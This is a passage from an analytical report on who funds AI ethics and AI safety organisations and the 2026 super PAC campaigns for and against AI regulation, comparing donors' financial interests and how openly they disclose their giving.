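| Siegel Family Endowment | Two Sigma, a hedge fund | Yes, David Siegel |

Two of the ten foundations, Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment, are each funded by a living billionaire. A third is funded by Kapor, who is very rich but hasn't been on the usual lists of billionaires. Five more are funded by the fortunes of people who have died, some of whom were billionaires. If "billionaire money" includes every large private fortune, the total is eight, all except Lumina and Mozilla.

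The number of members with living donors was higher in 2023, when they made up half of the coalition. They were Omidyar Network; the Democracy Fund, which Omidyar also founded; Kapor; Soros's Open Society Foundations; and the Heising-Simons Foundation, whose founders, Liz Simons and Mark Heising, are the daughter and son-in-law of the hedge fund manager Jim Simons. Open Society, Heising-Simons and the Democracy Fund left before Humanity AI began, as did the Wallace Foundation, whose money came from Reader's Digest. None of the four was a technology company's foundation.

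The founders haven't said how the $500 million divides among them, so counting foundations doesn't show where most of the money comes from. The Ford Foundation, with an endowment of $16 billion, could easily outspend several of the others together. "Billionaire money" would be a fair description of the whole coalition if Omidyar were paying for half of the total, but misleading if he were paying for a twentieth.

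Mozilla is one of the foundations that want to reduce the power of AI developers, but it owes much of its wealth to one of them. Most of the income from Firefox has come from Google, which pays to be the browser's default search engine. Mozilla owes nothing to a billionaire's gift, and Google's payments aren't donations, since Google gets something valuable in return. But a critic who traced a safety group's money this far back and found a similar link would certainly mention it.

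### What the groups will accept

The AI Now Institute, which became independent of New York University in mid-2022, has the clearest funding rule of the four ethics organizations considered here. It says it takes no money from corporate donors, including the technology companies it studies. Its money comes from foundations. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks the funding of advocacy groups, named five of them as of June 2024: Open Society, Ford, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Luminate. Pierre Omidyar founded the last two.

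A ban on corporate money therefore still allows billionaires' money. It protects AI Now from a company that might cut off a grant after a hostile report, but not from Omidyar, who could presumably end the grants from both of his organizations if he lost interest.

AI Now also says that its grants generally support its broad goals and aren't tied to particular projects. MacArthur, however, describes its $2 million grant as helping to expand AI Now's work on national security and AI. Both descriptions may be accurate, because this grant may be an exception or AI Now may have planned the expansion before it asked for the money. If AI Now took up the subject because MacArthur was willing to fund it, MacArthur would have been setting its agenda.

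Data & Society's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023) describes a more flexible approach, in which the institute judges each donor separately. Since January 2020, its policy has been to consider a donor's ethics, the other groups the donor supports and the conditions attached to the gift. The institute rejects donors whose conduct clearly conflicts with its values, or who might seem to influence its work, but it has no general ban on companies. Donors may stay anonymous to the public, but the institute must know who they are.

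Microsoft paid for the institute's start in 2013 and made its last grant in 2017. The institute's founder, danah boyd, was still a researcher at Microsoft in 2023. The institute seems unlikely to be under Microsoft's control after so many years without a grant. Still, if a safety group had started this way, its critics would probably mention it often.

Data & Society lists 23 supporters for 2025. Seven are among the founders of Humanity AI, so most of that coalition already knew the institute before Humanity AI awarded it $3 million. Four supporters trace back to three living billionaires: Omidyar Network and Luminate to Omidyar, Open Society to Soros, and the Siegel Family Endowment to David Siegel. The list also includes a technology ethics lab that IBM set up with the University of Notre Dame.

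Data & Society depends more on a few donors than its long list of funders suggests. Its *Financial Statements* (2026) report that three unnamed donors supplied about 64 percent of its $6.6 million in revenue in the year to May 2025. The year before, three donors supplied about 46 percent. These shares can vary widely from year to year because accountants count most of a firm multi-year pledge in the year the donor makes it. But losing any of the three would hurt, and government grants, which brought in only about $71,000, would not make up the loss. The $3 million for AI Civics equals about 45 percent of revenue for the year to May 2025.

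Donors also restricted about 86 percent of the year's contributions to particular purposes or later periods. That figure may overstate how much of the institute's research they chose, because a grant for a later year may leave the institute free to choose its subjects. But $3.1 million of the restricted money it used that year was for particular purposes, compared with $500,000 that was restricted only by time.

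Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the computer scientist who told Politico that he didn't want Congress to give its attention to science fiction, sits on Data & Society's board. So one of the critics in the best-known investigation of Open Philanthropy's money helps run an organization that depends partly on Omidyar's money. Venkatasubramanian may still be right about Congress, but people who make the symmetry objection have cases like this in mind.

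The Algorithmic Justice League's funding is harder to trace because it has worked through fiscal sponsors, charities that receive and manage money for a project that isn't a separate charity. The Ford Foundation lists its grants for the league under the sponsors' names. *New Venture Fund* shows $570,000 from 2021 to 2026, or about $114,000 a year, and *Allied Media Projects, Inc* covers the $710,144 approved in 2025, or about $355,000 a year. Ford has therefore roughly tripled its annual support.

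The league's other known donors have given through two more sponsors. The MacArthur Foundation's *YarnLabs* page lists grants of $45,000 in 2019 and $25,000 in 2020. The 2020 grant helped the league's team attend the Sundance premiere of *Coded Bias*, a documentary about its work. The Heising-Simons Foundation has given the league flexible support through Code for Science and Society. A search for grant recipients named the Algorithmic Justice League could easily miss all of this money. The league doesn't appear to have published a rule on corporate gifts.

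DAIR promised at its launch to be free of big technology companies' influence, but its *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute On Anniversary of Ouster* (2021) contains no rule about which gifts it would refuse. Its recent funding is much like its initial funding. MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* records $800,000 in 2025 to cover 22 months. The money is for general running costs, so Gebru is free to decide what DAIR studies. The Humanity AI grant added $500,000, but MacArthur also helps fund the Humanity AI pool, so DAIR has fewer independent sources of money than its list of grants suggests.

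All four organizations depend at least partly on large private fortunes, so the symmetry objection's factual premise is true in its broad sense. The narrower claim that they take living billionaires' money is clearly true of AI Now and Data & Society. DAIR also took such money at its start, from Soros at least, and it's uncertain whether the league does. Most of the grants whose amounts are known came from old endowments. But donor-owned companies, unlike foundations, don't have to publish their grants, so the public record probably overstates the importance of dead donors.

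### Donors on both sides

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's support for civil liberties work is one case of funding that crosses between the camps. The clearest example is EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI systems make decisions and maintains data sets for training them. It has received grants from both Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network, and from two AI companies, Hugging Face and Stability AI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

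Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, told the Chronicle that a well-known venture capitalist once offered to raise $100 million for the organization if it gave up its charity status. EleutherAI, whose annual budget was less than $3 million, refused. Foundations still ask her how they can be sure she won't "pull an OpenAI" and turn the nonprofit into a business. She wants there to be experts who understand how to build AI but have no financial stake in selling it, a goal that funders on either side could share.

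Omidyar Network's record is also mixed. In 2023 it put $30 million toward work on AI's present harms. In 2024 it took an ownership stake in Anthropic, which many AI ethics researchers regard as a product of the safety movement, saying it wanted to help hold the company to its ethical commitments. It also helped petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, which several AI safety groups also opposed. In 2023 Politico reported that a RAND researcher and Omidyar Network had been in contact about AI licensing, while Open Philanthropy was funding RAND's work on AI. This suggests that people in the two funding networks were discussing policy while their grantees were quarreling in public, though it doesn't show that they agreed.

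Some of the ethics camp's donors are also forming closer ties with AI companies. The Rockefeller Foundation, one of DAIR's first supporters, announced a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation in 2026 to help cities use AI in public services. Lucy Bernholz, director of Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab, had told the Chronicle a year earlier that foundations were mostly "doing the wrong thing" by pressing nonprofits to adopt AI. She thought they should pay for safety testing instead.

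The overlap between the camps is mostly in technical research and rules for AI companies, where someone worried about bias and someone worried about extinction can want the same test or law. These examples don't show that the camps are secretly one network. None of the named donors to DAIR or the Algorithmic Justice League is a leading funder of AI safety, and Coefficient Giving isn't among Data & Society's 23 supporters for 2025.

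## Who pays for campaigns for and against AI regulation

The donors who oppose AI regulation have a moral argument as well as a commercial one. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, so slowing it down would cost lives. He called such deaths "a form of murder". On this view, a donor who pays to defeat a restrictive AI law is helping to save lives, much like an effective altruist who buys malaria nets. But Andreessen counted only the deaths that delay would cause, and anyone who thinks advanced AI might also kill people has to weigh the two risks against each other.

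Andreessen also listed ideas that he thought had demoralized society, including both "existential risk" and "tech ethics". He evidently saw AI safety and AI ethics as parts of one campaign against technology, even though the two camps were attacking each other's donors at the time.

### A super PAC on the crypto model

Two years later Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a network of super PACs called Leading the Future. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz*. Longterm Wiki's *AI super PAC aligned with Techno-Optimist Manifesto* describes the network as grounded in Andreessen's philosophy. The network's leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, made a more modest case in public. They said that a "vast force" wanted to slow AI down and create "a patchwork of regulation",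 and that they would counter it. Vlasto had worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and Moffatt for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, so the network had links to both parties from the start.

The founders copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Vlasto also worked for Fairshake, and Andreessen Horowitz was one of its largest donors. Fairshake raised far more than it needed for ordinary campaigning, spent heavily to punish a few critics of the industry, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California, and claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto skeptic, lost his seat. Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. Fear of being targeted next could sway politicians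 even if they doubted that Fairshake had caused those defeats.

Leading the Future's main policy goal is a single national rule for AI, which would require preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws. The case for it is reasonable. An AI model is the same product in Ohio and in Oregon, and a start-up with ten employees will find it harder than Google to follow fifty different laws. Supporters also argue that conflicting rules would hold America back in competing with China.

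Congress hasn't written the national rule. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House passed in 2025 and the Senate rejected. The moratorium would have blocked state laws without putting a federal standard in their place. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Vlasto said his group was not against state laws and wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps lead the rival network, Public First, said that preemption of state laws would be natural if Congress adopted a comprehensive approach. So the two networks disagree less about whether Washington should eventually set the rules than about how strict those rules must be and what should happen in the meantime.

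### Leading the Future's committees and donors

The network's lead committee, also called Leading the Future, collects most of the money and passes it to two others. Think Big works in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones, which lets the same donors appear to each party as its friends. Late in the campaign, the network added Building the Future, which supports candidates who favor data centers and began running ads in mid-October 2026. The fifth part, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4) organization that runs issue campaigns and doesn't have to name its donors.

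The super PACs do have to name their donors. Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, each gave $25 million, half in August 2025 and half in February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White. Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. These four donors gave $75 million in total, nearly all of the $80.8 million that the network's super PACs reported. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000, and a company linked to the AI search firm Perplexity gave $100,000.

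Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, and in spring 2026 it put the total above $140 million. The lead committee's filings showed $75.54 million in receipts up to March 31, 2026, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future*, which is about $64 million less than the spring figure.

Part of the explanation is that the announced total covers affiliated groups, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* notes. Money given directly to Build American AI would count toward it without appearing in the super PACs' filings. Another part is probably a $25 million donation that the Brockmans promised but didn't make. Leading the Future had said that they would give $50 million in all, and in February 2026 it still expected the second half by the end of March. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the money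 never came. If the announced total included that $25 million, about $39 million remains, and outsiders can't tell how much of it Build American AI received or from whom.

Brockman told OpenAI's staff in June that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible about how much the super PAC had distracted them. Some employees had criticized his gift as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation. Brockman said he gave in a personal capacity, and OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. Stan also reports that the next month, some of the company's employees promised a total of over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC on the other side. The Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside the company for Brockman's change of mind. But the only reason he mentioned was the distraction, and a group that raises money by opposing him has an interest in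 claiming credit.

### Meta, the White House's allies and lobbyists

Other companies have paid for state-level campaigns. Meta funds super PACs that aim to shape AI policy in Texas and California, and it joined Google in backing another that focuses on California's legislature, according to the NPR report *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (WYSU, 2026). AI companies have good reason to target state legislatures, which have passed most of the AI laws that companies object to. National comparisons usually count only House and Senate races, so this spending is easy to overlook.

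Innovation Council Action, which David Sacks endorsed and which planned to spend more than $100 million, specifically supports President Trump's AI agenda. Its leader, longtime Trump adviser Taylor Budowich, planned to score members of Congress on their support for that agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. Such a scorecard can affect a vote in Congress before the group spends anything on an election. Because the group is a 501(c)(4) organization, the public can't see who funded it or whether it raised the sum it planned to spend.

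AI companies also lobby in their own names. OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company and the chipmaker Nvidia spent $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to figures NPR cites from Issue One, a group that wants less money in politics. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million. This lobbying continues after the campaigns end, whoever wins. NPR's report discloses that Anthropic is one of NPR's financial supporters.

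### Public First and Anthropic's money

A few months after Leading the Future appeared, Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, set up Public First to oppose it. Their network has almost the same design, with one arm for each party, but a 501(c)(4) organization called Public First Action sits at the top.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Lead super PAC | Leading the Future | Public First |
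| Democratic arm, and its spending | Think Big, $18.5 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC, $16 million |
| Republican arm, and its spending | American Mission, $16.3 million | Defending Our Values PAC, $7.4 million |
| Data center arm, and its spending | Building the Future, $2.5 million | None |
| 501(c)(4) organization | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Total spent on federal races | $37.3 million | $23.3 million |

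The spending figures come from Citation Needed's two trackers, *Leading the Future* and *Public First*. They cover only what the super PACs reported spending for or against candidates for Congress. By that measure, the industry's network spent more, but not overwhelmingly more.

Anthropic is the best-known donor to Public First Action. When it gave $20 million in February 2026, it argued that "vast resources" were going to groups that opposed safeguards and that it didn't want to stay uninvolved. Anthropic (2026) listed the policies it hoped to promote: transparency from the developers of the most powerful models, limits on AI chip exports, rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks, and no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. It gave another $20 million in July. By then it also wanted governments to be able to slow or block the release of a model that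 posed a serious risk of catastrophe.

Both gifts are for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", according to Anthropic's announcement of the July gift (Anthropic, 2026). Early coverage missed this condition. Bloomberg Government's headline was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), which is nearly the opposite of what the company now says it paid for.

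The condition on Anthropic's gift restricts Public First Action somewhat, but less than it seems to. If the group had $20 million from Anthropic and $20 million from other donors, and wanted to split its spending equally between education and elections, it could use Anthropic's money for all of the education and the rest for all of the elections. The condition would change its plans only if it wanted to spend less than $20 million on education. The gift could even help it campaign, because election work can't be its main activity, and spending more on education therefore lets it spend more on elections.

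Anthropic's leaders and staff have also given their own money, without this condition. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million in May 2026 to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff, gave $999,900, and three other employees gave between $250,000 and $500,000 each. Citation Needed's tracker combines these gifts under the company's name as a total of about $3.15 million, which a reader could easily mistake for a corporate donation to a super PAC.

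Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so about $60 million came from donors the group doesn't name. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google and X were among them.

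Some of the anonymous money has gone into election campaigns. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* worked this out by elimination. Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs, and the money of its only publicly named donor, Anthropic, couldn't legally be part of it. Between April and June, the group sent nearly another $10 million to its Democratic super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). By midyear, unnamed donors had supplied about $15 million for an election campaign whose main demand was that AI companies be more open.

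Public First Action declined to discuss its donors with Transformer. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave the super PAC $500,000 in his own name, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard", and it is common in Washington. But Transformer, which covers AI safety closely and often sympathetically, noted that Leading the Future's super PACs named their donors, and that Public First Action was then the only AI group of its type sending money to super PACs.

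### New York's 12th District

The two networks fought hardest over a congressional seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who once worked for the data company Palantir, entered the Democratic primary there in October 2025. He had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI developers to publish their safeguards and report safety incidents. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was nearly certain to win the seat.

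Leading the Future made Bores its main target. Governor Kathy Hochul signed his bill, the RAISE Act, after persuading the legislature to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future supported the final version but still opposed Bores, largely because he had wanted the stronger one. It nevertheless warned in an early ad that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" that would crush innovation.

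Think Big spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm then spent more in his favor. Citation Needed's tracker records $13.2 million from Public First, while *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives about $15 million. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, started a separate super PAC that spent $3.3 million on Bores. With Larsen's money included, City & State (2026) reports a total of around $18 million, and Fortune (2026) reports $19 million. On any of these counts, considerably more AI money supported Bores than opposed him.

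Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Lasher led 39 percent to 35 percent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat a candidate whose views on AI were close to those of the winner, Lasher. Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act too, and he supported a moratorium on new data centers. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. He also had an advantage unrelated to AI, since he had once worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, who chose him as his successor, as NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports.

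The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Calvin also thought it remarkable that the group didn't celebrate. Asked about the result, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Calvin's account is plausible, but Encode sides with Bores, and the $15 million his allies spent on him could also explain his rise.

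Leading the Future may have cared less about this seat than about the other politicians who were watching. White told NPR that one junior member of Congress wouldn't have much effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Bores had warned the spending would deter other lawmakers. Lasher was evidently not deterred, and neither was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who kept criticizing AI money after the White House pressed him to drop a transparency bill, and who won his state senate race. But both men spoke up, and any politicians who quietly decided not to write an AI bill wouldn't have made the news.

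### The November results

In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future had $34 million in cash in late October, but it spent only about $10 million on the general election in all, most of it on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million.

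Its largest spending on a competitive seat, through American Mission and Building the Future, supported Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the two groups' spending at $4.8 million. White counted nearly $4.1 million on the morning after the election, and her tracker now shows $5.2 million. Laurie Buckhout, a Republican House candidate in North Carolina whom Leading the Future had supported in her primary, also lost, after the Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her.

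Public First had mixed results on election night. It had spent $600,000 to defeat Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, who lost his seat. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whom it had helped in his primary, kept his seat. But it had spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques's primary campaign in Alabama, and he lost to a Democrat in a district the state had redrawn to favor Republicans. Most of the Republicans that either network supported in close races lost. Public First still called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation.

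In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, presented this as an admission of failure, but Altman was speaking before the general election, so he can't have been judging its results. He also had a reason to sound unenthusiastic, because OpenAI had spent the summer denying that Leading the Future represented it.

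### What the results can't show

Before November, both networks could claim excellent records. By CNBC's count, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported up to July had won their primaries, one had lost, and two were awaiting results. Public First had won every race it entered except the one in Manhattan. After November, both networks looked like failures. It is hard to judge the effect of the money from either record.

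A super PAC can easily raise its success rate by spending modest sums on candidates who are going to win anyway, which also pleases the future members of Congress. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how well this worked for Fairshake, a crypto group that advertised a success rate of about 92 percent in 2026. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake spent about half of its $154.5 million on candidates who lost.

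Losses are hard to interpret too. If a super PAC's ads add two percentage points to a candidate's margin wherever it spends money, a candidate who would have lost by 5 points loses by 3, and the group records a failure even though its ads helped. With the same two-point effect, the group records a victory it didn't cause when a candidate who would have won by 20 points wins by 22. The ads change the winner only where the candidate would otherwise have lost by less than two points, so a count of wins and losses depends mostly on which races the group chose.

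Election results in 2026 also depended on the national mood. Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans. These included Texas, Kansas and South Carolina, according to Friedman (2026) in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*. Republicans lost even in Kansas, so the Republican loss in South Carolina can be explained without the dispute over AI money. About half of Leading the Future's spending had gone to support Republicans.

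Sherrod Brown's two Senate campaigns in Ohio are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. Fairshake spent heavily against him in 2024, and he lost. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate, more than it had ever spent on a race, and he won. The comparison is imperfect because he had a different opponent and ran in a much better year for Democrats, but his 2026 win makes it much harder to believe Fairshake's claim that it removed him in 2024. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the crypto and AI industries together lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, and that $74.7 million had gone to the losing side of those races. Ohio accounts for most of that money, so the total is weak evidence about AI money in particular.

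The election results also don't show what voters think about AI regulation, because many of the ads weren't about it. American Mission spent about $372,000 in Texas on an ad that praised a Republican candidate, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior" and didn't explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won his primary. Ballot measures are better evidence of what the public wants, at least on data centers, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 state and local measures on general election day.

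To find out what the money caused, researchers would need other methods, such as comparing neighboring areas that saw different numbers of ads or polling the same voters before and after a campaign. The money's effect on legislation would be even harder to measure. Researchers would have to find out whether lawmakers who had seen what happened to Bores introduced fewer AI bills than similar lawmakers who hadn't, but by 2026 nearly every lawmaker interested in AI had heard of him.

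### Critics of both networks

Public Citizen, a watchdog group, calls Fairshake and its imitators "corporate supremacist" super PACs. It objects to an industry collecting a huge sum and threatening to use it against anyone who favors rules for that industry. Rick Claypool, a research director there, told Sledge that the AI companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centers and AI systems that "no one asked for". This explanation fits the networks' retreat from contested races. It fits a little less well with the group's larger complaint, because an industry that had to hide from voters hadn't bought their votes. Claypool could fairly answer that a failed attempt to buy an election is still bad, and that the next attempt may be better planned.

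Moffatt and Vlasto reply that they choose candidates for their commitment to a national framework that creates jobs and protects "the safety of users, families, and communities". Public First's spokesman has argued that this is a pretense and the network wants no regulation at all. The network's support for the final RAISE Act is evidence against that charge, but its backers also supported the moratorium, which offered no federal rule. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the network didn't answer The Intercept's questions, including some about more than $30 million it had routed through new Delaware companies.

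The Campaign Legal Center, which works for stricter rules on money in elections, criticizes both sides. Its report *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and 501(c)(4) organizations. The total includes both Anthropic's gifts and Andreessen's, because the Center believes a few companies and very rich people are drowning out everybody else, whichever policy they prefer. This is the most consistent form of the objection to wealthy donors, but the combined total doesn't show that Andreessen's $25 million was meant only for elections, while Anthropic's $40 million may not go to elections.

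Critics often say that Anthropic wants regulation to help its own business. Anthropic replies that good regulation means more scrutiny of companies like itself. This reply is weaker for export controls on chips, which Anthropic also hoped Public First Action would promote, because they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

Public First's donors can also argue in their defense that they didn't start the spending. Cohen told Transformer that he gave because of Leading the Future's spending and wanted to counteract as much of it as he could. Leading the Future's founders had said much the same about the "vast force" on the other side. Donors who believe they are responding to the other side can't easily stop while it continues, even if both sides would be better off keeping their money. The Campaign Legal Center proposes limiting what companies and billionaires may spend on elections, but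 that would require overturning the legal framework the Supreme Court set out in *Citizens United*.

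## How donors' interests, concentration and disclosure compare

All three camps take money from large private fortunes, so a critic who objects to only one camp's donors needs to point to a relevant difference. The public record allows a rough comparison of what the donors stand to gain, how much of each camp's money comes from its biggest donors, and how much outsiders can find out. No camp does best on all three. The opponents of regulation have the clearest financial interest, and AI ethics probably has the widest spread of donors. In the 2026 elections, Public First, which wanted AI companies to be more open, disclosed the donors behind a smaller share of its money than its main rival did.

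### Financial interest

A donor's financial interest in a policy depends on whether the policy they pay to promote would make them richer or poorer. Each policy has to be judged separately, because the same donor can gain from one rule and lose from another.

Greg Brockman is the easiest case because he had to answer questions about his wealth in court. During the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that his stake in the company was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money in it, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). He and his wife gave $25 million, about 0.08 percent of that stake's value, to the super PAC Leading the Future. If the super PAC's work raised OpenAI's value by even 0.1 percent, his stake would gain nearly $30 million before tax, which is more than the couple gave.

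Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer confronted Brockman with a line from his 2017 journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The entry is weak evidence about a political gift he made eight years later, when he already had far more than $1 billion. But the size of the gift doesn't rule out a financial motive, because it was so small next to what he owned. Brockman says he gave in a personal capacity. That is a good reason not to treat the gift as OpenAI's, but it doesn't remove his own financial interest, because he holds his OpenAI shares personally.

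Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's financial interest is harder to quantify, because their firm's money is spread over many private companies. The Campaign Legal Center names Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia as the major venture capital investors in AI. A venture capital firm profits when it sells its share of a start-up for more than it paid, and a law that adds costs or delays a product tends to lower the sale price. The single, light national rule that the two men are spending money to get would therefore probably make them richer. But a serious accident or a public revolt against data centers could cost investors more than any state law would, and stricter rules might prevent either.

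Andreessen may well believe everything in his manifesto. Someone who thinks AI will prevent millions of early deaths would want to invest in AI companies and would want fewer laws restricting them. In that case, the same belief explains both his investments and his donations, and the investments are not evidence that he is insincere. They are still a reason to check his claims about regulation more carefully than if he had nothing at stake.

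Many investors have money in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the fight between the super PACs isn't simply one company's investors against the other's. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites a count by PitchBook, which tracks private investment, of at least 95 such investors, including Sequoia and Founders Fund. They gain little from a rule that moves customers from one company to the other, and they lose from a rule that is expensive for both, so light regulation is usually better for them.

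AI safety's donors have mixed interests. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, so they no longer profit from it personally, but the nonprofit would have more to spend if the shares rose. Anthropic's executives and staff, who paid for part of Public First's election campaign, have a personal stake. Some of the rules Public First wants, such as a power to block the release of a dangerous model, could cost Anthropic a great deal, while limits on chip exports could help it.

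Pierre Omidyar made his fortune from eBay, and rules on surveillance or biased software would add some costs for online marketplaces too. If he still owns eBay shares, his giving probably runs slightly against his financial interest. However, two of Humanity AI's founders, Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation, have also invested in the AI industry. Omidyar Network (2024) announced that it had bought just under 50,000 Anthropic shares from FTX's bankrupt estate, and that Ford and the Nathan Cummings Foundation had bought shares too. Ford put in $5 million, Omidyar Network $1.5 million and Nathan Cummings $1 million, at about $30 a share, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. (ImpactAlpha discloses that Ford is one of its investors.) So AI safety's biggest donor and two of AI ethics' best-known donors have all bought Anthropic shares.

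The amounts are very different from Brockman's. Ford's $5 million was about 0.03 percent of its $16 billion endowment. If Ford has kept the shares, they may be worth much more now, but even a hundredfold rise would make them worth only $500 million, or about 3 percent of the endowment. No one at Ford can keep the gain personally.

Ordinary investments probably matter more to the big endowments than these special purchases do. Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI companies need, is the world's most valuable company, so anyone who owns a fund that tracks the American stock market has a good deal of money in AI. To use invented figures, suppose a $16 billion endowment has a tenth of its money, $1.6 billion, in technology shares. A law that cut the value of those shares by 10 percent would cost the endowment $160 million. Since a foundation pays out about 5 percent of its assets each year, its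 grants would fall by about $8 million a year. A foundation that pays people to curb the power of AI developers is therefore probably acting against the financial interest of its own endowment.

Mozilla's interest depends on the policy. A law against biased hiring software would hardly affect it, but a rule that stopped Google from paying to be a browser's default search engine could eliminate much of its income. Mozilla would be on the same side of that question as Google, one of the developers whose influence Humanity AI wants to reduce.

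### Giving against one's own interest

The OpenAI employees who promised more than $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance were supporting tougher rules for their own employer. Employees of AI companies often own shares, so these donors were probably acting against their financial interest. That is good evidence that they weren't trying to get rich, but it isn't evidence that they are right about AI or that a group that depends on their money would feel free to disagree with them. Such donors may be harder to contradict than donors who stand to profit, because people who give up money for a cause often care about it more.

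The sacrifice can also be smaller than it looks. A person whose fortune falls from $10 billion to $9 billion can still buy almost anything they could buy before. They may care more about being listened to or eventually being proved right, and a large gift can help with both.

A company can profit from supporting a law that hurts its industry. Suppose an industry makes $100 billion a year in profit and one company takes 20 percent of it, or $20 billion. A new law reduces the industry's profit to $90 billion but drives out enough competitors to raise that company's share to 25 percent. The company now makes $22.5 billion, which is $2.5 billion more than before, and it can still truthfully say that it supported a law that was bad for its industry. This is the regulatory capture that David Sacks alleges, though California's SB 53 is a poor example of it.

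Readers can therefore use a donor's financial interest to decide which claims to check hardest. Brockman and Andreessen warrant more scrutiny on this test than Ford or Omidyar, with Anthropic's shareholders somewhere in between. But a donor with nothing to gain can still set a field's agenda, and that was the main charge against AI safety's donors.

### Concentration

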